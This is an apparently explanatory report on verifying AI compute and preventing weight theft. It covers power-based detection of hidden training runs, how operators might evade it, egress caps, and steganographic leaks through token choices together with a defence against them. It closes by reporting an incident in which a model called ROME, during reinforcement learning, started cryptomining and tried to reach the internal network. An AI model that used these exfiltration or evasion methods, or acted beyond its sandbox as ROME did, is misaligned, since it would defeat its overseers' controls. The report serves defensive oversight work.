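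A verifier would also have to keep the operator from tampering with the sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident housings, cameras, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. The sensors could also reveal confidential details of the operator's models, since researchers have used the magnetic signals from GPUs to work out the design of the models running on them. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors read the sensors only on site and under the operator's supervision, and that the operator be allowed to examine a random sample of the devices.

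At Kimpson's recording rate, one probe produces about 35 gigabytes a day, so probes on all 83,000 GPUs at the Meta site would produce nearly 3 million. A small processor beside each probe could greatly reduce this by calculating the 25 features and discarding the raw signal, but someone would still have to install and maintain 83,000 probes. Covering several GPUs with each probe would reduce the number of probes, but neither study tested whether hidden training would still show up in the combined signal.

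## What a building's power meter shows

An inspector who can't fit a probe to every GPU could put one meter on the cable that supplies the whole building. One meter is much easier to install and guard than 83,000 probes, but it shows only the combined power draw of every chip, fan and pump. An inspector might still hope to learn whether a large training run is under way, mainly from the rhythm of the power draw, and how much computation the machines have done, mainly from the total energy used.

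### Why training has a rhythm and serving users doesn't

Because the GPUs in a training run compute and wait in lockstep, their power swings add up. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a simple estimate for NVIDIA's H100, which draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. The power supply loses a tenth of the electricity it takes in, so on the grid's side each chip's swing is

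(700 − 100) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 667 watts

If 100,000 chips went from full power to idle at once, the building's load would drop by 66.7 megawatts. Real chips may not fall all the way to idle. Estimates of the drop range from about 30% in one widely used power model to 80–95% in *EasyRider*.

Inference servers also have busy and quiet moments, but they come at different times on different machines. If N machines each vary by s watts, the total varies by about

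N × s when they move in step
√N × s when they move independently

If 10,000 machines each vary by one kilowatt, their total power draw varies by 10 megawatts when they vary in step and by 0.1 megawatts when they vary independently. A single inference server repeats a short cycle for each token it generates, but requests constantly join and leave the group it is processing, so the cycle's length keeps changing and it has no steady frequency.

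### Measurements on real machines

In *POLCA*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) measured this difference at Microsoft. They ran language models on two servers with eight A100 GPUs each and recorded the chips' power ten times a second. At the start of each request, prefill caused a spike that usually lasted less than a second and often exceeded the chip's rated power. Decode then drew lower, steadier power. Servers handling different requests spike at different times, so Patel and colleagues expected the spikes to even out across a cluster.

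Data from Microsoft's own clusters were consistent with this. Inference clusters never used more than about 80% of the power set aside for them, while training clusters reached about 90% because their peaks coincide. Training power can also swing by up to 37.5% of the cluster's allotted power within two seconds, according to Microsoft's measurements on the web page *training vs inference*.

In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) tested how the swings in power draw grow with the size of the job. They fine-tuned a language model and trained an image generator on up to 16 nodes of four H100s each, also taking ten readings a second. The standard deviation of the power draw grew in proportion to the number of nodes, so it was about eight times as large with 16 nodes as with 2. If the nodes'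 power draws had varied independently, it would have been less than three times as large.

This is good evidence that the nodes' power draw rose and fell together, but not that training steps caused all of the swings. The largest swings, between about 12 and 48 kilowatts on 16 nodes, came mainly while the software paused training to generate test images, which is inference. Vercellino and colleagues also took their readings from the chips and processors and added them up afterwards. A building's meter would record the same swings mixed with the power used by everything else in the building.

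### Following a rhythm that drifts

Companies rarely publish power readings from whole data centers, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests its detector on simulated ones. The training readings come from a model that Ko and Zhu (2025) built to study power-grid stability. In that model, power stays high for 55 to 80% of each training step, then drops by about 30%. The cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference model themselves. It combines a steady load, irregular variation from decode and short pulses from prefill.

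In every simulated building, one main job uses 90% of the AI power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs use the rest, whether or not the operator is hiding anything. The detector has to classify the main job as either inference, as declared, or training.

A real training run doesn't repeat at a perfectly steady rate. An overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. This spreads the signal over many frequencies, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency picks up only a little of it. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

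The software cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame it calculates how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

V = (1/n) × [ΣLⱼ − λ × Σ|kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

n is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, counted from 1 to 23. Lⱼ is the natural logarithm of the signal's strength at that frequency divided by the median strength in the same frame. The second sum penalizes jumps between frequencies, and its weight, λ, is 1. If a training rhythm is 20 times as strong as the median in every frame, L is about 3. If the rhythm also drifts to a neighboring frequency 12 times, the score is 3 − 12/36, or about 2.7. In inference the strongest frequency jumps around at random, so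 any path has either weak signals or large penalties. Kimpson and colleagues show an inference trace that scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

In tests on 200 simulated traces of each kind, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker detected every training run when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% at the largest drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% at a level of drift where the tracker detected every run.

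These rates apply to single five-minute windows, and a day has 288 of them, so a 1% false-alarm rate means almost three false alarms a day in a building where nothing is wrong. The rate also depends on how closely the simulated inference resembles real inference, and nobody has compared the two using measurements. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made their simulated inference noisy, so the detector should do better if real inference is less noisy.

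The tracker's frequency range may be a bigger concern. It looks for steps that last between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* puts steps on large clusters at one to ten seconds. A model with 400 billion weights that learns from 16 million tokens per step needs 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per step. On 16,000 GPUs, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a step takes about six seconds, so the run's main rhythm would fall outside the tracker's range. This matters because regulators care most about the largest runs. Kimpson and colleagues say an inspector could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames, but they didn't test this.

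### How fast the meter must be

In the simulations, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over one second reduced detection just as much, even with 20 readings a second, because each average covered a full cycle of a power pattern that repeats every second. The highs and lows cancel out, so every average is nearly the same.

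Two readings a second may also be slightly too few in practice. At that rate, rhythms faster than one cycle a second show up as false, slower ones. The tracker found the faster rhythms anyway, but many meters filter them out, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to capture them.

Few instruments already in data centers are fast enough, so a regulator would probably need to install its own meter, though ten readings a second is a modest requirement. Meta's panel sensors take one reading a second and could follow a six-second step if someone adapted the detector to look for it.

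### Detection and cost when the operator hides the run

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm, at 46 settings in total. The tracker still detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of them. Two of the other three settings made training take at least 2.6 times as long and hid no more than 24% of windows. The third used the only method that worked well, which they also tried in a second form. This method doesn't slow the chips, but the model learns less from each token, so the operator needs more computation to reach the same result.

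| Form of the strongest method | Five-minute windows missed | Runs detected within a day | Extra computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 100% | 267% |
| Second | 73% | 87% | 93% |

The third column is higher than the second would suggest because the researchers combined evidence from many windows. They compared each window's score with those of 5,000 windows without a large training run. If a share p of those windows scored at least as high, the new window contributes a factor of

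1 / (2√p)

The monitor multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that ranks in the top 1% contributes a factor of 5, so five of them in a row are enough. A median window (p = 0.5) contributes 0.7, which lowers the product. Over 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the monitor raised three false alarms.

For the second form, the monitor flagged 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. It would probably never have flagged most of the others, because their windows looked too much like those of a compliant building. An operator who knew this could hide a run, at some speeds, by using about 93% more computation. The example run of 100 days on 29,000 H100s would then take 193 days, or 56,000 chips to finish in the same 100 days. The 93% comes from a model with only 30 million weights, and careful tuning reduced it to 81%. Nobody knows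 whether it would be higher or lower for a large model.

### Harmless loads that look like training

The tracker detects a repeating schedule, and other work can have one too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model and gave them to three classifiers, which used the tracker's score or other features of the power trace. Each classifier labelled every one of the five as training at least 97% of the time. The loads were:

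- a program that carries out training steps but throws away each update
- a program that calculates gradients without updating any weights
- a non-AI program that repeats the same calculation at a similar pace
- a power controller that switches up and down in a regular cycle
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts

The first is unlikely to worry an inspector, since an operator has little reason to imitate the activity it is accused of. The last three could get an innocent operator into trouble. The researchers found a controller cycle on an A100 that repeated about every two to three seconds whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large building, because controllers on separate chips aren't synchronized, so their cycles mostly cancel out.

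Some ordinary AI work may be harder to rule out. Kimpson and colleagues mention batch inference, where the operator runs a large set of prompts at once, and groups of servers that do only prefill. In Vercellino and colleagues' experiment, inference on the test images made the power draw of 16 nodes rise and fall together. A more sensitive meter wouldn't help if two jobs draw power in exactly the same way, because a detector that uses only power can't tell them apart.

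An inspector could list the building's known rhythms in advance and check new detections against the list, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. This requires access to the hardware, and it is much less useful if the operator is allowed to do some training, for instance below a size limit. The meter would then constantly pick up rhythms from permitted training, and the inspector would have to work out how large each run was.

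### Batteries and power smoothing

Grid operators dislike the rhythm of training because it can destabilize the grid, a concern unrelated to AI regulation. Large power grids naturally oscillate at frequencies that overlap with those of training, and a load that swings at the same frequency can make the oscillations worse. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, warn that the swings in power draw keep growing. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* argues that software changes can only partly solve the problem and that operators need a hardware solution.

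Operators often cap the power each chip may draw, which *Lit Silicon* (2025) describes as an effective way to limit the swings. If chips that fall to 100 watts can rise only to 500 instead of 700, the swing shrinks by a third. The rhythm remains, so a cap alone shouldn't make much difference to an inspector.

Batteries and other energy stores can do much more. They charge while the chips wait and discharge while the chips compute, so the building draws a nearly constant amount. The energy they need to hold is surprisingly small:

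energy per cycle = swing × b × (1 − b) × step length

where b is the share of the step in which the chips are busy. For the 66.7-megawatt swing, with b = 0.8 and a step of ten seconds, this comes to 107 megajoules, or about 30 kilowatt-hours. An electric car's battery holds more. The expensive part is the equipment that moves the energy, since it would have to absorb about 53 megawatts for two seconds in every step, and the constant cycling wears out the store.

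How much this weakens the signal depends on how thorough the smoothing is. Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that suppresses a band of frequencies around the rhythm. Detection fell by at most two percentage points when the equipment removed half of the signal at the center of the band, but fell to between 45 and 63% when it removed 90 to 100% around one cycle a second. Some runs remained visible because their rhythm was outside the suppressed band. The researchers didn't simulate an energy store big enough to flatten the load completely, but they accept that one would erase the rhythm at the building's meter.

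Operators have good reasons to install energy storage that smooths the load, so a flat load is evidence neither of bad intent nor of an absence of training. Thirty kilowatt-hours of storage can replace 50 megawatts for only about two seconds, so a drop at the end of a training run would still show up, though the load also drops when any other large job ends.

The inspector's best response is to move the meter to the chips' side of the store, where the power draw still rises and falls. Metering the store itself would also work, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. Both options are fairly simple if one store serves a whole building or a row of racks. If each rack has its own store, the inspector needs meters inside the racks and loses much of the convenience of measuring from outside.

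### Why the same energy fits different amounts of work

Smoothing barely changes the answer to the second question, because an energy store returns most of the energy it takes in, so the total stays nearly the same. The earlier estimate of 49 gigawatt-hours for a run of 10²⁶ operations assumed that every operation uses the same amount of energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the energy per operation can vary.

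A chip uses energy mostly when its transistors switch on or off. Arithmetic with long numbers switches more of them than arithmetic with short ones, and multiplying by zero switches relatively few. Researchers measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on an A100 (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). The number format accounted for a factor of 13.5 and the values for a factor of almost 2. Where the chip kept its data changed the energy use by only 4%, although the researchers expect a larger effect for work that is limited by memory. Voltage also matters, but they couldn't control it and assumed a factor of about 1.5.

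If a meter shows that a chip spent 100 joules on arithmetic, the chip may have done 10¹⁴ operations at one picojoule each, or half as many at two picojoules each. An operator that declares the smaller number could be telling the truth or hiding half of the work.

### The limit on hidden work

This variation lets an operator hide work from even a perfect meter. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much, assuming that the inspector can confirm by other means that the declared work ran and which number format it used. The table defines the quantities for one A100 whose operator declares 16-bit work.

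| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| T | Length of the period | Any |
| F | Peak speed in the declared format | 312 trillion operations a second |
| M | Most declared-format operations possible in the period, F × T | Depends on T |
| D | Declared operations | Operator's choice |
| h | Share of capacity the declared work takes up, D ÷ M | 0 to 1 |
| H | Hidden operations | Unknown |
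| d | Energy per declared operation | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules |
| c | Energy per hidden operation | At least 0.51 picojoules |
| B | Energy for everything except arithmetic | Uncertain by w × T |
| w | Uncertainty in that background power | 41.2 watts |
| γ | Peak speed of the hidden format compared with the declared one | 2 |
| β | Most hidden work the meter can't exclude, as a share of M | To be calculated |

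The meter records the total energy,

E = d × D + c × H + B

and the inspector knows only E and D. Honest work could use as much as the highest d and the highest B allow, so the inspector can't object to any total up to

d(max) × D + B(max)

Now suppose the declared work and the background actually used as little as possible. The difference is energy that could have paid for hidden operations. Dividing it by the cost of one such operation gives

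H ≤ [(d(max) − d(min)) × D + w × T] ÷ c

The hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves 1 − h for anything else, so

H ≤ (1 − h) × γ × M

The smaller of these two limits, divided by M, is β.

Take a period of one hour in which the declared work uses 30% of the chip's capacity. M is 312 × 10¹² × 3,600, or 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations, and D is 3.37 × 10¹⁷. The uncertainty about the declared work is 1.09 picojoules per operation, or about 367,000 joules in total. The background adds 41.2 × 3,600, or about 148,000 joules. Together they could pay for

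515,000 ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 1.01 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations

This is 0.90 of M and three times the declared work. The chip would have had time for 1.4 × M, so energy sets the limit in this case.

| Declared share of capacity (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

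More declared work gives more cover but leaves less time. The two limits meet at 0.42, where β reaches its worst value of 1.16.

Real operators may be unable to hide that much, because the calculation sets every quantity to the value that most favors them, all at once. To see how much operators could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of real runs on an A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work, but one also did hidden work. The largest hidden load they could add without using more energy than a plausible honest run was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, while the declared work took up 0.216. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would be a serious gap in an inspection.

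### What would tighten the limit

The limit falls if the inspector knows more. Each row of this table adds a condition to those above it.

| Added condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The inspector has confirmed the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The inspector re-runs the declared work and measures its energy | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as realistic language-model inference | 0.071 |
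| The chip was in use throughout, so its background power varied less | 0.059 |

Re-running the work helps only if the inspector uses the same clock speed as the operator did. There is currently no practical way to determine that speed from outside the chip, and without it the limit stays at about 1. The 0.34 figure also depends on the inspector's chips using almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2 to 3% between four A100s but didn't compare different chip models.

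The third condition gives the biggest improvement after that, but it is an assumption about the hidden work, which the inspector can't observe. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which is useless. When the researchers measured a layer of a real language model working on real text, it used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, though they don't claim that all useful work uses this much. If the inspector assumes only that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as serious training most likely would, the worst case is 0.66, or 0.23 after re-running the declared work.

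All of these numbers come from one GPU model, measured with the GPU's own energy counter instead of an outside meter. An outside meter would also record power-supply losses and cooling energy, which would add uncertainty and raise the limit.

Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the calculation to a whole data center, where an operator could also choose how to spread the work over the chips. But if Meta's 83,000 GPUs were all A100s and the limit of 0.059 held for each, simple multiplication suggests an operator could hide about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations from the meter in 100 days. That exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, even with every condition in the table met.

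## Outbound network traffic and the theft of a model

Stealing a finished model barely changes power or chip readings. But a thief who takes the weights over the network has to send the whole file out of the data center, and network staff can measure that traffic.

### What a traffic record contains

Routers and firewalls typically write a short summary of each connection, called a flow record. It lists the two computers' addresses and port numbers, the start and end times, and the number of bytes and packets sent in each direction. (The receiving computer uses the port number to identify which program the data are for. Encrypted web traffic usually goes to port 443.) An administrator might learn from one record that a GPU server sent 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address between 2:10 and 2:50 in the morning and received almost nothing in return.

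Encryption hides the names and contents of files but not the addresses, timing or size of a transfer. The name of the website often remains readable too, since many programs send it unencrypted when they open a connection. Some companies route outbound traffic through a proxy, a relay server that decrypts and inspects it. This can catch a careless employee, but if a thief encrypts the weights before sending them, decrypting the connection reveals only random-looking bytes.

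Flow records can also be incomplete, because busy routers often log only about one packet in a thousand and estimate the rest. This hardly matters for a stolen model, since a terabyte fills more than 600 million packets and would leave over 600,000 in the log. A request of ten packets, by contrast, has only about a 1% chance of appearing at all.

### Warning signs

An unusual volume of outbound traffic is the most obvious sign of theft. Staff can compare what a machine sends with what it normally sends, and with what it receives. They also need to watch the total sent from the whole site. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a thief who controls 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which wouldn't stand out on any of them.

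A large upload to an address that nobody has used before is another possible sign of theft, since most servers contact the same few addresses every day for storage or software updates. This sign is less useful on a cluster where researchers download software from all over the internet or AI agents browse the web, because new addresses appear there constantly.

An outbound tunnel is a connection that carries other connections inside it. Firewalls usually block connections that start outside but allow many that start inside. An intruder can therefore have a program on the server connect to a machine they control, then send commands back through that connection. In the flow records, this may appear as a single encrypted connection that stays open for hours or days, but employees' remote-access software can look much the same. Some tunnels hide data in the lookups that turn website names into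 addresses. These tunnels are practical for commands and passwords but not for a large model, because each lookup can carry perhaps 150 bytes and stealing a terabyte would take nearly 7 billion of them.

The clearest sign of theft is outbound traffic from a machine that should have none. Servers used for training exchange data with each other and with storage, and many have no reason to contact the internet. Any internet connection from one of those servers is either a mistake or a violation, so staff don't have to decide how much traffic is unusual.

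Operators can also enforce such rules automatically. *SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Snowflake, a cloud data company, does this for programs its customers run. For each job, a central service draws up and signs a list of the addresses and ports that the job may contact. Software on the computer running the job checks every packet against this list, and blocks and logs any violation. Permitted packets go to a separate relay server, which checks them again, so an intruder who takes over the first computer still can't send data to a forbidden address. The system also limits bandwidth, which stayed within 2% of the chosen limit in tests.

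According to Sharma and colleagues, who work at Snowflake, the system handles millions of jobs a day and the packet check adds less than 50 microseconds of delay in 99% of cases. They designed it for general cloud work and report no tests against attackers. A thief could still send data to an address on the list, such as a storage service that the job legitimately uses.

### How long it takes to copy a model

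A model with one trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to send it is the number of bits divided by the connection speed. The table also includes the 115-gigabyte model from the first section.

| Outbound speed | 1 terabyte | 115 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.6 hours |
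| 1 gigabyte per day | 1,000 days | 115 days |

At 10 gigabits per second, the thief could finish before anyone read the alert, so the system would have to block the transfer automatically. At 100 megabits per second, staff would have most of a day to stop the theft of the larger model. At a gigabyte a day, that model may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it.

A company that serves a model to the public can't use such a low cap. A hypothetical service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 4 terabytes of legitimate text daily, four times the size of the model. Rinberg and colleagues say that traffic at inference data centers is often hundreds of gigabytes a day.

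How well a thief can hide in this traffic depends on how much extra volume the staff would overlook:

days needed = size of the model ÷ (normal daily traffic × share the thief can add unnoticed)

Suppose the people monitoring a cluster would overlook a 10% increase in outbound traffic. On a research cluster that normally sends out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could take 1 gigabyte a day and would need 1,000 days to steal a terabyte. On a cluster that sends out 4 terabytes a day to serve a trillion tokens, the thief could take 400 gigabytes a day and finish in two and a half days. Even if the serving cluster sent out only 400 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 25 days. Volume is therefore a much stronger sign of theft on a research cluster than on a serving cluster.

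Research clusters sometimes send out large files legitimately, for example when staff back up a checkpoint or move a finished model to the data centers that will serve it. These transfers are easy to verify because staff schedule them and know the destination. However, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, warns that organizations often protect backups and leftover checkpoints less carefully than the main copy. The research cluster's traffic records will not show a theft from a backup site.

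### Capping outbound traffic

An alarm gives staff a chance to interrupt a theft, whereas a cap on outbound traffic slows every theft from the start, even one that nobody has noticed. The cap has to be on equipment that the thief doesn't control, or the thief can remove it.

Anthropic introduced egress bandwidth controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections known as ASL-3. The controls limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights, and they let security systems block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic describes the controls as preliminary, and its announcement gives neither the size of the cap nor any test results. The company expects to lower the limits so far that even an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected.

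Anthropic says in its longer report on ASL-3 that setting limits on outbound traffic has also already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's internal systems. The report also describes a rule that employees must give a reason and get a second person's approval to access weights. Anthropic didn't design ASL-3 to stop sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers, who would be the most likely to steal a model slowly enough to stay under the limits.

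A cap is also a step toward an air gap, which keeps the weights on a network with no internet connection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design that uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND recommends it mainly for national security and emergency response, because the limited connectivity and fixed software would make it impractical for most other uses.

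*Securing AI Model Weights* also lists ways to steal a model that would get around a network cap. Many experts consider side channels, such as radio emissions or changes in power use, too slow to leak a whole model. But side channels could leak the key to an encrypted copy, since a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes. Air gaps can fail too. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated had about 300 unintended communications a year.

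A thief might reconstruct a model by sending it a very large number of ordinary queries. Experts disagreed on whether this could recover the weights, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". A thief can also train a new model to imitate the original's answers, and collecting those answers produces the same kind of traffic as a busy customer. Traffic records alone would be poor evidence of either method.

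Because of these gaps, staff also need to know who opened the files. An access log can reveal a thief who carries the weights out on a portable drive, which wouldn't show up in a traffic log. Even at the lowest of RAND's five security levels, a company logs which account accessed the weights and when. At the next level, it makes these logs uneditable and either prevents unapproved copies or searches its network for them.

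### Compressing legitimate text

A serving cluster could have a tighter cap on outbound traffic if its legitimate text were compressed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests how far language models can compress that text.

Ordinary compression software reduces most text to about a third of its size. A language model can do better because it predicts which token is likely to come next. In a method called arithmetic coding, the sender and receiver both run the same model, and a token to which the model gives probability p takes up about

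−log₂ p bits

A token with a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The better the model predicts the text, the smaller the compressed version.

A general model with 7 billion weights compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, a compression ratio of 0.18. Versions of the model fine-tuned for particular topics reached 0.09, or 0.10 when software had to choose the version from the user's prompt alone. The original size is measured using a simple code of about 15 bits per token, which is already less than half the size of ordinary text. At a ratio of 0.10, a trillion tokens would take up about 190 gigabytes.

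The model can also rewrite an answer more briefly before compressing it. On competition math problems, this cut the compression ratio from 0.073 to 0.039, and choosing the shortest of ten rewrites lowered it to 0.034. The user gets a different, terser answer, which may be fine for a math problem but less so for a story.

The next table applies these ratios to the trillion-token service. It assumes that the cap equals the volume of legitimate text and that a thief can use a tenth of the cap.

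| Form of the text | Volume per day | Time to steal 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 4 terabytes | 2.5 days |
| Ordinary compression software | 1.3 terabytes | 8 days |
| Fine-tuned language model | 190 gigabytes | 53 days |
| Rewritten, then compressed | 70 gigabytes | 140 days |

A thief can compress weights too, though generally less than text, so a theft could be somewhat faster than the table suggests.

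The method in the paper's title goes much further. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. A stronger model inside replies, so only ten bits have to leave for each answer. At an average of 500 tokens per answer, a trillion tokens a day is 2 billion answers, which would need 2.5 gigabytes. But the answers are much worse. With the ten bits, the small model solved between 7 and 72% of the problems that it had previously failed and a stronger model could solve, depending on the benchmark. On the easier benchmarks, it did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so the stronger model's replies added little.

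Rinberg and colleagues suggest using these methods to tighten egress caps, but they tested only the compression. A real service would have to run an extra model twice for every answer, once to compress it and again to restore it. The copies of the model used for each step must also make identical predictions. A tiny rounding difference between computers can change a prediction and make the rest of the message unreadable from that point.

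### Re-checking outputs against the model

A cap on outbound traffic doesn't distinguish ordinary answers from ones that contain stolen data. If "big" and "large" are equally likely as the next word, an uncompromised server picks one at random, but an intruder who controls the server can pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The answer still reads normally. Hiding data this way is called steganography, and the best methods can hide almost as many bits in a text as the text would occupy after ideal compression. In the worst case, 190 gigabytes of compressed answers could contain nearly 190 gigabytes of weights. The thief would need accomplices posing as customers to collect the answers, so the real amount would probably be much smaller.

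The defense in *Verifying LLM Inference* works because the server's choice of words isn't truly random. It depends on a seed, a starting number from which the software calculates all its "random" numbers. In the version that Rinberg and colleagues tested, the server uses the seed to generate a number gᵢ for each possible token i, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability pᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total:

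chosen token = the i with the highest log pᵢ + gᵢ

A separate, protected server that has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat this calculation. If it produces "big" but the answer that was sent contains "large", somebody may have tampered with the answer.

Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the checking server already has the full text and can process it all at once, as in prefill. The server needs to check only a random sample, as long as the thief can't predict which messages it will pick. A service that sends 1 terabyte of text a day, at 2 kilobytes per message, sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them contain hidden data, checking one message in 5,000 would find about 1,000 of those a day.

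Honest servers sometimes produce an unexpected token too, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were so close to a tie that rounding could change the winner. A thief can use these near-ties without being caught. If the checking server would accept any of Aₜ different tokens at position t, then

hidden bits in an answer ≤ Σ log₂ Aₜ

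A position with only one acceptable token can't hide anything, and a position with two can hide one bit.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real users and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest model, a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one from a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day, and about 50 days from the service that sends out 4 terabytes a day. These times assume that the thief makes full use of every near-tie, which would be difficult, so a real theft would probably take longer.

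The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. The rate appears to apply to individual tokens. If so, checking a trillion tokens would flag between 100 million and 10 billion harmless ones. Staff would have to add up the flags by user or machine and look for totals that are too high. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of grouping to each company, because the best choice depends on how the thief spreads the data.

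The method also assumes that the intruder hasn't compromised the checking server or the logs, and has no other way to get data out. By itself it only detects hidden data, though a company could block it by holding back answers until they pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues didn't test prompts designed to produce as many near-ties as possible. Such prompts might let an intruder hide more data.

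One of the authors works at Anthropic, which has since built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it now also signs all its internal token traffic to detect changes, and that the signing had caught one rare, harmless glitch. This suggests that signing can detect small errors, but it is little evidence of how the prototype would perform against a skilled thief.

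### Harm that takes only a few bytes

Volume limits protect weights because weights are large, but many harmful actions involve almost no data. A command that deletes a company's database can be shorter than 100 bytes, and an AI agent may be able to break into another organization's server with a few requests of several kilobytes each. Ten kilobytes is one part in 400 million of what the trillion-token service sends in a day. A cap of 1 gigabyte a day would delay the theft of a large model for years but still allow 100,000 10-kilobyte requests a day.

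RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass on some of the trade secrets companies use to build better models.

The size of a request doesn't depend on what it does. An agent that logs in to a website with a stolen password sends about as much data as one that uses its own, and if the connection is encrypted, the flow records will be practically identical. Checking that the output came from the model doesn't help either, because the model really did produce the harmful request.

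The destination of outbound traffic is more useful. If an agent needs to reach only the company's own code library, a firewall can block everything else, and any attempt to reach another address is a reason to investigate. But an agent that does research on the web has to contact thousands of sites, and a list of permitted addresses can't stop it from attacking one of them.

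## How unauthorized AI activity was noticed in practice

In 2025 and 2026, several AI companies found that their own agents had done things nobody asked them to do, such as mining cryptocurrency or breaking into another company's servers. (An agent is a language model that can run commands and use other software.) In the two incidents with the most detailed public accounts, network and security tools raised the first alarms. Staff received those alarms early but took much longer to work out what had caused them.

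### ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a language model that Alibaba-linked researchers in China trained to work as an agent. During reinforcement learning, ROME attempted tasks by running code in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from other machines. The researchers call each attempt an episode.

Early one morning, the team met urgently because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach other parts of the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptomining. The training curves, which track how well a model is learning, had shown no earlier sign of the problem.

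The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected a misconfigured firewall rule or an outside intruder. That was a sensible guess, since intruders often use stolen servers for mining, as REF3364 later did. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers then compared the firewall alert times with their training records and found that the unusual outbound traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

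The episode logs are much better evidence than the match in timing between alerts and training episodes, because they showed the agent itself starting the commands that led to the traffic. Nothing in the task instructions called for this. Matching times alone would be weak evidence, because a large training run has many episodes going on at once and almost any alert will coincide with some of them. *Let It Flow* doesn't give the number of alerts or episodes, so outsiders can't check how consistently the times matched.

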